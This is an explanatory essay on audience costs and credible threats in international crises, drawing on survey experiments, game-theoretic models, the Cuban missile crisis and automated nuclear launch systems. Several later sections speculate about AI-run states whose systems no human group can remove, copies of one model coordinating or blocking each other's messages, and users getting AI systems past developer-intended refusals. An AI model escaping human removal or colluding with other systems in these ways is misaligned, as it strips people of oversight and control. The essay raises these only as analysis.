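Chinese respondents objected to broken threats, but their disapproval did not grow steadily with each step of escalation as it did in the United States. Li and Chen suspect that people gave the government some credit for showing strength. If so, escalating further may not commit a Chinese leader more firmly to his threat, although it would in Fearon's model.

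In May 2015 they gave another 2,114 people a more realistic story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised troops and never sent them than when it stayed out from the start, and 10 points higher when it sent them and then withdrew. Of the disapprovers who gave a usable reason, 62 per cent cited damage to China's reputation.

People who disapprove of a leader's foreign policy do not necessarily punish the leader. When Li and Chen asked what people would do if they were unhappy with foreign policy, 40 per cent said there was nothing they could do, 17 per cent would complain on social media and 2 per cent would protest. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population, so these figures may exaggerate how outspoken people are.

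The effect was also smaller among Communist Party members, at 6.3 points compared with 11 for everyone else. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on Weeks's claim that insiders hold the leader to account. It is weak evidence against her, because her claim is about the few hundred people who choose China's leaders, whom no survey has reached. Ordinary party members have no more say in that choice than other citizens.

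*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two further experiments in China. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster (vague threats that came to nothing). According to a summary by PoliSciData, they also viewed restraint more favourably when propaganda presented it as a step towards future success. If a government can talk its public out of being angry, that anger constrains it less, and a rival that knows this should treat the anger as a weaker sign of the government's resolve.

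### Can outsiders tell who holds power?

Plotters have to hide from the leader, and therefore from foreigners too. Weeks answers that outsiders need only know a plot is possible, and she cites articles in the London *Times* about Khrushchev's insecurity before and after the Cuban missile crisis. The articles show that newspaper readers could have known about his insecurity, but not that American officials considered it when they judged his threats.

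Regimes also change while their institutions keep the same names. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile *Jessica Weeks* lists Mao Zedong with Saddam Hussein as an unchecked ruler. Mao's successors shared power more widely, and in 2016 a contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Weeks's book inferred from her argument that the United States and China were unlikely to fight in the years ahead. Two years later China abolished presidential term limits. The Politburo still meets, but foreign specialists disagree about whether its members could block any of Xi Jinping's decisions. Even if they could, their power would add nothing to the credibility of his threats if Washington believed they couldn't.

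### Who could punish the rulers of an AI-run state?

None of these scholars studied AI, so applying their conditions to it is inference. In case 1, where AI systems decide but voters can remove the government, the audience already exists, but rivals would have difficulty seeing its power because they would have no record of ministers losing office over a system's decision. The new democracies Weeks studied had formal rules for removing leaders, but nobody had seen the rules work, and targets resisted these states far more often than they resisted stable democracies. An AI-run state might face similar doubts until voters had removed a government over a failed bluff.

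In case 2, human rulers no longer need the public but may still need officers, company heads or engineers. Officers who command human troops would resemble the members of a junta, but they would lose that position if the ruler could command automated forces directly.

The heads of the firms that supplied the AI systems could threaten to cut off service. They would be few and could easily talk to each other, so they might coordinate better than generals. But they might not care whether the ruler kept his word abroad as long as he paid his bills, in which case the second condition fails. They would also probably make their threats in private, where a rival could not see them.

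The most powerful group might be the engineers who can retrain the AI systems or switch them off. Whether they could act together would depend on who received the reports from AI surveillance of them. If only the ruler did, they would be as exposed as Stalin's officials, but if a committee did, their position would be closer to that of Khrushchev's colleagues. Even then, a foreign government that knows who the state's generals are might not know who holds the access codes.

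Protest would be a weaker signal in case 2, because the signal depends on the government fearing the crowd. If a government in the one-threat game valued staying in power at 50, and backing down in front of an angry crowd carried a 10 per cent chance of losing power, its expected loss from backing down would be 5. That was enough in the game to make the target concede to every threat. If automated police cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.5, and the target would concede to only one threat in 21. A government with such police could fill the streets with protesters whenever it liked, so a rival that knew about the police would learn very little from the protests.

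Weeks's work brings to mind a fourth case, in which AI systems make the decisions and the public can't remove them, but a handful of engineers or company heads can. This would be the nearest AI equivalent of a single-party regime. Those few people could serve as a domestic audience if they cared about broken threats and foreigners knew they could remove the systems.

In case 3 no human group can remove the systems, so only other AI systems could act as the audience. Suppose separate systems ran the army, the treasury and diplomacy, and any two could suspend the third. Two of them might coordinate quickly, unless the third could read or block their messages. If all three were copies of the same model, they would probably assess a crisis the same way, and the other two would have little reason to punish the one that backed down from a threat. Whether they penalized a broken threat at all would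 depend on their training and instructions.

The risk of removal also deters bluffing only if the leader wants to stay in power. Weeks does not need to list this as a condition, because human leaders nearly always want to keep their jobs, and some are killed when they lose them. An AI system might not care whether it was replaced, in which case the risk would not deter it. For the risk to make the system's threats credible, a foreign government would have to know that the other systems could suspend it and that it wanted to avoid this. Foreign governments can learn from the news that a president has fallen, but they might not notice if a state replaced one AI system with another.

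### Where the comparison with a dictator fails

Case 3 looks at first like an extreme personalist dictatorship, because nobody can organise against those in charge, who can watch everyone and decide who holds office. If the state did behave like one, Weeks's estimates would suggest that its threats would meet a military response about 1.8 times as often as a stable democracy's.

But personalist dictators are less secure than they look. They rotate officials through different jobs, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile, so that none can build a following, and many rely on the army to put down opposition at home. AI systems that no human group could remove would not need to hold troops back to protect themselves. Targets may resist personalist rulers because they think the army is needed at home, which would not apply to an AI-run state, or because the ruler has no audience, which would fully apply.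 Weeks's data cannot separate the two explanations, so the figure of 1.8 is a poor forecast for an AI-run state even if it is right about dictators.

The comparison is also a doubtful guide to how often such a state would start wars. Weeks argues that personalist regimes are belligerent partly because no one can remove a reckless leader, a problem case 3 shares. But she also attributes their belligerence to the kind of person who wins a struggle for sole power. AI systems could come to run a state without winning such a struggle, and their readiness to use force would depend on their training and instructions.

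## The view that domestic audiences make war more likely

An audience that makes a threat believable also makes it harder to abandon. In the numerical example of Fearon's 1994 model, nearly a third of crises ended in war, although every leader who fought would have done better to give up on the first day. Each leader gains by exposing himself to punishment at home, but if both do it, they can end up in a war that neither wanted.

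### When both leaders promise too much

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, studied negotiators who publicly announce in advance the terms they will secure. The announcement gives a negotiator leverage if people at home would punish him for accepting less. But if both negotiators face similar penalties, they make incompatible demands, and both end up worse off than if neither had made an announcement.

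Suppose two governments, A and B, have 100 points to divide and would normally split them evenly. Before the talks, each leader can promise the public at least 60 points, and he then loses half a point at home for each point he falls short. If only A's leader has promised, each point he gives up below 60 lowers his payoff by 1.5 points and raises that of B's leader by only 1. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the split that maximizes the product of the two leaders' payoffs, gives A exactly 60. If both have promised, they still split the points evenly, but each leader falls 10 points short of his promise and loses 5 at home.

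| Who makes a public promise | Payoffs if each missing point costs 0.5 | Payoffs if each missing point costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| A only | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| B only | A 40, B 60 | A 40, B 60 |
| Both | A 45, B 45 | War: A 38, B 38 |

With the smaller penalty, A's leader does better by promising, whether or not B's leader does. He gets 60 instead of 50 if B's leader stays silent, and 45 instead of 40 if B's leader also promises. The same is true for B's leader, so both promise and each gets 45. Each would get 50 if neither could speak in public, and Leventoğlu and Tarar offer this as a reason for secret negotiations.

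Tarar and Leventoğlu extended the argument in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), finding that leaders can use public commitments for leverage even when each side knows everything about the other, and that war becomes possible when both do so. The last column of the table gives an example. Each side would lose 12 by fighting and have an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth 38 to each. A leader who fights does not break his promise. Once both leaders have made promises, an even split is worth only 35 to each, and no other split gives both 38, so they fight.

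If one leader speaks first, the other does best to stay silent and take 40. If neither knows what the other will say, in equilibrium each makes the promise five times in six, and war follows in about 69 per cent of disputes. Both leaders in this example already know each other's resolve, so better intelligence about the rival's costs would not prevent these wars.

The sceptics' evidence counts against this view as much as against Fearon's. If leaders rarely use public threats to bind themselves, they will rarely trap each other this way. Germany compromised even in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, after Kiderlen had stirred up the German public.

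### What retreat costs, country by country

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to estimate how much each country's leaders suffer for backing down, and what would happen if they suffered more. They treat the relationship between two countries as a game played every month without end. Each month the two are at peace (1), in crisis (2) or at war (3). Both countries choose an action on the same scale, where 2 is a threat or similar move and 3 is an attack, and the more hostile action sets the next month's state.

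Country *i* suffers its audience cost in any month when

aⱼ ≥ s > aᵢ,

where s is the current state and aᵢ and aⱼ are the two countries' actions. In a crisis, for example, a country that chooses peace while its rival keeps up the pressure suffers the cost. If both choose peace in the same month, neither does. Governments in the model look ahead, so one may accept the penalty today if it expects a lasting peace in return.

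Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then searched for the audience costs that would make the real record most likely, assuming that both countries in each pair were playing an equilibrium of this game. The estimates depend mainly on how often a country starts disputes and how often it backs down. The model also accounts for the two countries' levels of democracy, relative power and trade, and for each country's wealth and army size.

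The record comes from the incident reports of the Militarized Interstate Dispute project. It covers 179 pairs of countries that had clashed at least once, over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. More than 95 per cent of those months were peaceful. "War" here means that one country attacked the other. Many of these wars were brief clashes, since 54 per cent of war months were followed directly by peace.

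Every country's estimate was a penalty, although the method could also have produced a reward. The table gives averages for groups of countries, in the model's units.

| Type of country | Average audience cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not autocratic, no foreign rival, directly elected executive | 17 | France, Brazil |
| Not autocratic, no foreign rival, executive not directly elected, free press | 17 | Mostly parliamentary democracies |
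| Not autocratic, at least one foreign rival | 14 | United States, India, Iran, Russia |
| Autocratic, with legal provision for removing the executive | 12 | China, Vietnam |
| Not autocratic, but with no rival, direct election or free press | 11 | Indonesia, Cambodia |
| Autocratic, with no such provision | 8 | Saudi Arabia, Swaziland |

Democracies have higher audience costs on average, but the correlation with the usual democracy score is only 0.18. Having foreign rivals predicts audience costs better, and countries with rivals tend to have lower ones. South Korea's audience cost is about the same as North Korea's, perhaps because voters under constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war.

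The ranking of individual countries is harder to believe. Cyprus, the Dominican Republic and Norway rank highest, Nepal and Bangladesh rank lowest, and Belarus and Turkmenistan have substantial audience costs. The method cannot produce an estimate for a country that never had a dispute, because a larger assumed audience cost would always fit that record better. A high estimate may therefore partly reflect a history of few disputes rather than an unforgiving public. Estimates also tend to be less precise for countries with only one crisis in the data.

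The estimates don't settle the sceptics' main question either. They measure what a country loses by retreating first, whether or not its leader had made a threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco take no position on what causes that loss, which could include anger at a weak policy or damage to the country's reputation abroad.

### Bolder leaders, more cautious rivals

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco used their fitted model to estimate the effect of a small rise in one country's audience cost. In 78 per cent of cases that country would back down less often, and in 75 per cent its rival would back down more often. The country would therefore gain more from disputes, and in 81 per cent of cases it would start more of them. Earlier statistical studies had found the opposite, but Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco think such studies mislead because they leave out how rivals adapt.

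In 84 per cent of cases, the rival would adapt by starting fewer disputes, since it could expect to lose them. The one-threat game had a similar pattern. A high enough audience cost led every challenger to make threats, but no wars followed because the target always gave in.

When a country's audience cost rises, its rival's added caution usually outweighs its own added boldness. Raising one country's audience cost makes peace more likely in 65 per cent of cases, and raising both countries' costs equally does so in 80 per cent of pairs. In 8 per cent of pairs, a rise on either side makes peace less likely. In another 54 per cent, a rise on one side makes peace more likely and a rise on the other makes it less likely.

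These percentages count cases and don't measure the size of the effect. For North and South Korea, raising both audience costs by about two units would make peace 8 percentage points more likely. For Israel and Lebanon, the direction of the effect depends on which country's cost changes. Lowering Israel's cost by one unit would make peace about 2 points less likely, while raising Lebanon's by one unit would make it 10 points less likely. Both countries would start fewer disputes if Lebanon's cost rose, but their disputes would last three to four months longer over the range that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco examined.

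Lebanon fits the view that domestic audiences make war more likely, since higher audience costs there make a conflict harder to end. Such cases are a minority in these results but not rare, with 35 per cent showing less peace. All of the figures are calculated from a fitted model, not observed in countries whose publics became more or less forgiving. As anecdotal support, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco cite Israel's invasion of southern Lebanon in 2006, when its parliament was too divided to punish the prime minister, but a single war with many other causes adds little evidence.

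### How much punishment is best for a country

If higher audience costs can help or hurt, citizens might want to choose them carefully. In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) derived the rule that would serve citizens best when they can see whether their leader settled or fought, but not the terms of the settlement.

The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. The home country holds 40 of 100 points. Its leader knows his chance of winning a war, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. He can leave things alone or start a crisis. If he starts one, the foreign state makes an offer, and he accepts it or fights. He bears half the cost of war that an ordinary citizen does, and values his job as much as the whole prize.

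| | Cheap war | Expensive war |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of war to home citizens / foreign state | 10 / 20 | 30 / 40 |
| Chance of keeping office after leaving things alone | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of keeping office after starting a crisis and settling | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of keeping office after fighting | 65% | 55% |
| Foreign state's offer | 70 | 90 |
| Chance of war | 20% | 0 |

In both columns the leader starts a crisis if his chance of winning is above 50 per cent. When war does little damage, he fights if that chance is above 80 per cent and otherwise accepts the offer of 70. Citizens accept a one-in-five risk of war because the rule raises their average result from 40 to 57. Ashworth and Ramsay think this casts doubt on the old liberal argument that a country would be peaceful if the people who bear the burden of its wars controlled it.

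War never happens under the rule for an expensive war, even though that rule punishes settling more than fighting and so seems the most likely to trap a leader. The foreign state knows the rule and offers enough to make every leader settle. But only one side in this model has an audience. If the foreign leader had promised his own public not to give up more than 40 points, he could not easily offer 90, and both sides would be in the trap that Leventoğlu and Tarar describe.

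Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, gave both sides a domestic audience, asked when a powerful mediator could rule out war, and found that the answer does not depend on audience costs. A mediator who never lets the two sides fight cannot test what their leaders claim, so every leader will say whatever gets him the best deal. The settlement therefore has to satisfy the strongest leader each side might have. If the strongest possible leader on each side would expect to get 55 of the 100 points in dispute from a war, no settlement can guarantee peace, however forgiving the publics are.

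Liu's result limits how far audiences can be blamed for war, but it concerns only what is possible when the penalties at home suit the settlement. Badly chosen penalties can still wreck a deal. The share of the cost of war that leaders bear themselves does matter in Liu's model, because a leader who escapes most of it expects more from fighting and is harder to satisfy.

### Threats and concessions in private

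Leaders can avoid the trap by making threats and concessions in private. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which the target's leader also has an audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it is easier to give in to, because the target's public does not see its leader back down.

In the one-threat game, the target concedes if it is more than two-thirds sure that the challenger is resolved. If the target's own public would make its leader suffer a loss of 4 for giving in to a public threat, he would have to be more than 93 per cent sure before he gave in to one. He would therefore concede to a private threat that he thought 70 per cent likely to be real, but resist a public threat that he thought 90 per cent likely to be real. Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over Alaska's border, in which President Theodore Roosevelt pressed Britain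 in private.

Rivals may even help each other hide military interventions. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that governments keep interventions covert, and that their opponents often stay quiet about what they discover, because both fear public pressure to escalate. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots during the Korean War. American officials knew but did not tell the public, which might have demanded a response against the Soviet Union itself.

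The best-known secret concession ended the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of his own from Cuba. The Jupiters were obsolete, and Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think the trade was fair. But he had publicly insisted that the Soviet missiles be removed, and a trade would have looked like giving in to a threat at an ally's expense.

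That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided that Moscow never mentioned it in public. The president's only public offer was a promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. When the Soviet government sent a letter recording the arrangement, Robert Kennedy handed it back and told Dobrynin that such a document could ruin his political career if it came out. The United States had removed the Jupiters by the following April.

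Some invented numbers show how secrecy could change the president's choice. Suppose that losing the Jupiters would do him 1 unit of harm, the public's anger would add 9 if it found out about the trade, and an air strike on Cuba, with the risk of a wider war, would do him 6. He would choose the air strike over a public trade, which would do him 10 units of harm. But he would choose a secret trade with a one-in-ten chance of leaking over the air strike, because the trade's expected harm is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9.

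Kennedy may have been less trapped than this. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that the president had prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would propose the trade publicly. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have used it. If he would have, the fear of punishment at home made him hide the concession but would not have made him go to war.

The secrecy also protected only Kennedy. Khrushchev could not reveal what he had obtained, so he appeared to have retreated for very little. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 included Cuba among their complaints.

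### What the public loses when leaders hide their dealings

Secrecy helps leaders start crises as well as end them. Eden hid his plan with France and Israel from Parliament in 1956, and later denied knowing that Israel would attack. Before the missile crisis, the Kennedy administration ran a sabotage campaign against Cuba that American voters could not object to because it was secret. The campaign was probably one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles.

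Ashworth and Ramsay find that citizens do better when they can see the terms of a settlement. In the example where war does little harm, they could then threaten to dismiss a leader who started a crisis and settled for less than 80 points. He would refuse any lower offer, so the foreign state would offer 80. The citizens' average result would rise from 57 to 72. The country would be more aggressive, with its leader starting a crisis in 80 per cent of cases instead of 50, but the risk of war would fall from 20 per cent to zero.

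Hidden concessions can mislead later governments too. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, admitted in 1988 that keeping the Turkish missile trade secret had let others believe that firmness alone had won. An official who believed this might refuse the kind of compromise that had ended the crisis.

These objections are weaker against a concession kept secret for a few months than against a secret plan for a war. Voters could still have judged the bargain over the Jupiter missiles when they learned about it later, but they could not undo the invasion that Eden had planned in secret.

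### Retreat without a penalty

By inference, a state run by AI systems that no human group could remove (case 3) could abandon a demand without its rulers suffering for it at home, and they would not need to hide a concession from the public. Two such states could not trap each other with promises to their publics, but they could still go to war because each misjudged the other's resolve.

Easier retreat would also weaken the state's bargaining position. In the 100-point example, a democratic rival can bind itself with a promise, but a state with no audience cannot. The rival would get 60 and the AI-run state 40, unless the AI-run state's systems had some other reason to refuse that split. The AI-run state could make it easier for the rival to back down by keeping the rival's retreats secret, as the Soviet government did for Kennedy.

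Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's results suggest that a country whose audience cost fell would usually start fewer disputes and face more of them. The results are a doubtful guide to what would happen if that cost fell to zero, because every country they studied faced some penalty for retreating. If part of that penalty was damage to the country's reputation abroad, an AI-run state might still face that part.

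Bluffing would become more attractive, as it is in the one-threat game when the audience cost is 0. Rivals would learn to discount the state's threats, including sincere ones.

The same change would remove a restraint on starting wars. In Ashworth and Ramsay's example of a war with small losses, citizens punish their leader slightly more for fighting than for settling, to make up for the losses the leader escapes. Human rulers who no longer needed the public (case 2) would escape both the losses and the punishment. By Liu's reasoning, they would be harder to satisfy with a settlement. AI systems would not suffer in a war as citizens do, so they could be just as hard to satisfy unless their designers made them count the citizens' losses.

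## The view that machines can bind a state without an audience

Fear of punishment at home is one of several things that can make a threat hard to withdraw. Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the car and the other sees it, the second driver has to swerve because the first no longer can. If a state could bind itself in the same way by handing a decision to a machine, its rulers could make threats that were hard to withdraw even if no voters or party officials could punish them for backing down.

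Such a device would matter most for nuclear threats, because audience costs are too small to bind anyone to a nuclear war. In the one-threat game, an audience cost of 5 was enough to make an unresolved challenger fight. If the war were nuclear and meant a loss of 1,000, the challenger's leader would fight only if backing down brought a worse punishment at home, and losing office is not as bad as a nuclear war. A computer set to launch by itself would not compare these losses unless it were programmed to.

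### Dead Hand

The nearest real example is a Soviet system from the Cold War called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), once somebody had activated it, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If it didn't, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

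Dead Hand therefore still left the decision to a person. It moved the choice from the country's leaders to an official in a bunker, who might be readier to launch but might also refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. The official in the bunker could have hesitated too. That possibility makes an accidental war less likely, but it also makes the threat less certain.

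Dead Hand was also built to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is the easiest nuclear threat to believe. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence, because hardly anyone believes a threat to use them for conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether full automation could make even a threat of conquest work.

### Estonia, 2030

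They ran three survey experiments about an invented crisis. It is 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ended, and Vladimir Putin's Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

In one version, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and whether Britain should join in crossing it.

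In the first study, each person read one version, and the automated one stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Real systems might allow a human override, so the second study left out the sentences about who had the last word. The third study used this milder wording with British Members of Parliament (MPs) and showed each MP both versions because few took part.

| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
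|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| People | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | Not clearly |

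Automation made the MPs more cautious without making them think a nuclear attack more likely, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought they could more easily explain a retreat to British voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. In that case, automation would work partly by lowering the audience costs of the state under threat. The result may also be due to chance. The nine-point difference amounts to ten or eleven people, and the average answer moved by less than a fifth of a point on the full seven-point scale.

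*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also tested a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after Putin's explicit threat and 39 per cent after the automated one. Nearly all of that small increase came from making the threat explicit, which a human leader can do without a machine.

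Another limit of all three studies is that everyone who read about the automated threat also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, the target would have to find this out for itself. The experiments therefore estimate how much automation adds to a threat once the target accepts that the automation is real. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could weaken the effect, but they expect automation to strengthen a threat at least somewhat as long as the target thinks there is some chance the machine is on.

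### What the machine could cost its owner

Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the threatening state, and an accidental nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If the machine were sure to win the concession, and the chance of an accident were *p*, switching it on would be worth

10(1 − p) − 1,000p.

This is above zero only if *p* is less than 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

Even that is generous, since the state might have won the concession without the machine. If the machine raised the chance of success by only nine percentage points, to borrow the MPs' figure, it would add 0.9 to the state's expected payoff. The chance of an accident would then have to be below about one in 1,100.

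A target may also cross the line on purpose. A leader with an angry public can still back down and lose office, but a machine that nobody can stop will start the war. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of people still supported crossing Putin's line. A government that switched on such a machine to win a concession worth 10 would need to be about 99 per cent sure that its target would not cross the line.

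Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" reduces this danger. He imagined two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one could frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. Similarly, a state could threaten a small risk of war instead of certain war. Suppose crossing the line carried a 2 per cent chance of a launch, and the target had 10 to lose by conceding and 1,000 to lose in a war. Resisting would then be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the target should concede. If it resisted anyway, the threatening state would face an expected loss of about 20. But nobody knows how to build a launch system with a 2 per cent chance of firing, or how a target could check the figure.

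Nobody knows the chance of an accident either. There is almost no real data on nuclear war for a system to learn from, and officials may trust a computer's warning where Petrov did not. Computers can also act before anyone can correct them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

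A launch system could also tempt rivals to attack it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games, run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might persuade a target to give way. This works only if giving way gets the machine switched off. They asked people about the risk of a mistaken launch when NATO had *not* crossed the line. If NATO faces that risk whether or not it complies, the risk gives it no reason to comply.

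### Four ways to pay for credibility

Automation is an extreme way of tying hands, and a state without an audience has less dangerous options. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sorts costly signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
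| **Paid now** | Sunk cost, such as building a base abroad | Reducible cost, such as building bomb shelters |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost, such as maintaining the base | Tied hands, such as an audience cost |

A reducible cost is one that the state recovers, at least in part, by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters are a waste of money if there is no war, but they save lives if there is one, so a state that has built them has less to lose by fighting. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and this was among the last reports Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. It came with other alarming intelligence, so nobody can say how much it influenced him, but any influence it had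 did not depend on American voters punishing anyone.

Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
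|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs made a threat more believable only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, a threat with a low cost was no more believable than one with no cost, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests that the sender is unwilling to accept a higher cost.

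All four groups in the first column read about a costless threat, yet their average scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so differences in wording mattered about as much as most of the costs did. Reducible costs show the steepest rise partly because they start from the lowest score, and at the high level they did no better than tied hands. The experiment is fairly good evidence that costly signals are more credible than costless ones, but weak evidence about which kind of costly signal is most credible.

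### Weapons without soldiers

Other signals work by putting people in danger. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia. A force like this can deter an invader even if it is too small to win, because its soldiers would be among the first to die, and their deaths would make it hard for governments at home to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire, and it depends on a domestic audience that cares about the dead. If robots replaced the soldiers, an invader could destroy them without provoking much anger.

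Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, argue that autonomous weapons prevent states from sending some important signals because they allow states to use force with much less money, political support and loss of life. They expect the effect to vary with the balance of power. A strong state facing a weak one could signal credibly with these weapons and would no longer need tripwires. Two states that can badly hurt each other would still have to put soldiers or civilians at risk to be believed.

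*Cheap fights, credible threats* takes a more favourable view of drones, arguing that they let a state sustain a long conflict and promise precise punishment, and that they change the relative costs of war. Its survey of 259 foreign military officers found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. This fits the sceptics' finding that rivals pay little attention to such signals, although officers' opinions are not evidence of what governments do in a crisis.

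The two views are compatible, because cheap weapons change both who is willing to fight and what a signal reveals. If drones made war cheap enough to raise the share of resolved challengers in the one-threat game from 30 to 70 per cent, just above the two-thirds at which the target concedes, every threat would succeed without an audience. But the target could not learn which challengers were resolved by seeing who sent drones, since any challenger could afford to send them. Cheap weapons also help a state much less if its rival could strike back at its cities.

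### Promises not to use an advantage

Self-binding could also make promises believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. They are not certain that this is possible, but fear of it could lead a rival to attack first. They therefore ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to threaten other states' survival.

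Audience costs are a poor guarantee of such a promise. Patell and Guest think it unclear that American voters would punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Snyder and Borghard's view of voters suggests that voters would not. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that dominated all the others might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest accept that some cost would remain, and cite a survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs made assurances more credible.

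Suppose, for illustration, that a preventive war would leave each side 30 worse off, and that an aggressive American government would gain 100 by crushing its rival while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to prevent the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then crush the rival as well. A sunk cost therefore cannot show the rival which government it faces, since the aggressive government would match any that the restrained one would accept.

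Tying hands works better if the penalty is large enough. An aggressive government would still gain 80 by breaking its promise if the penalty were 20, but it would keep its word if the penalty were 120. The rival still would not know whether the government was aggressive, but this would no longer matter. This is the binding effect from the one-threat game, applied to a promise.

However, the penalty must be larger than the gain from crushing the rival, and that gain grows with the AI advantage. If the gain rose to 1,000, a penalty of 120 would be far too small. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add a type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and so may the old one once he has overwhelming power. A signal that was honest when a government sent it may therefore be a bad guide to what the country does ten years later.

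### Escrow, shields and built-in refusals

Patell and Guest consider several ways to raise the penalty without relying on an audience. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. Money would be a poor choice, because a country with very powerful AI might grow so rich that it would hardly miss the money. They prefer AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state with overwhelming power might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

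A related idea is an automatic penalty. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, a switch could cut the power to crucial military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule. Once a participant formally complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A false alarm would be much more dangerous with data centres than with sanctions, and a rival might try to cause one.

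Making the forbidden act impossible would be safer still. Weapons could carry locks that let them fire only in response to an attack, although both sides would have reason to try to fool the sensors. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its own location. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help crush another country. Patell and Guest describe this as an unsolved technical problem, because users often get AI systems to do things their developers meant to prevent. Even a system that refused every such request might help with ordinary research that led to a decisive weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

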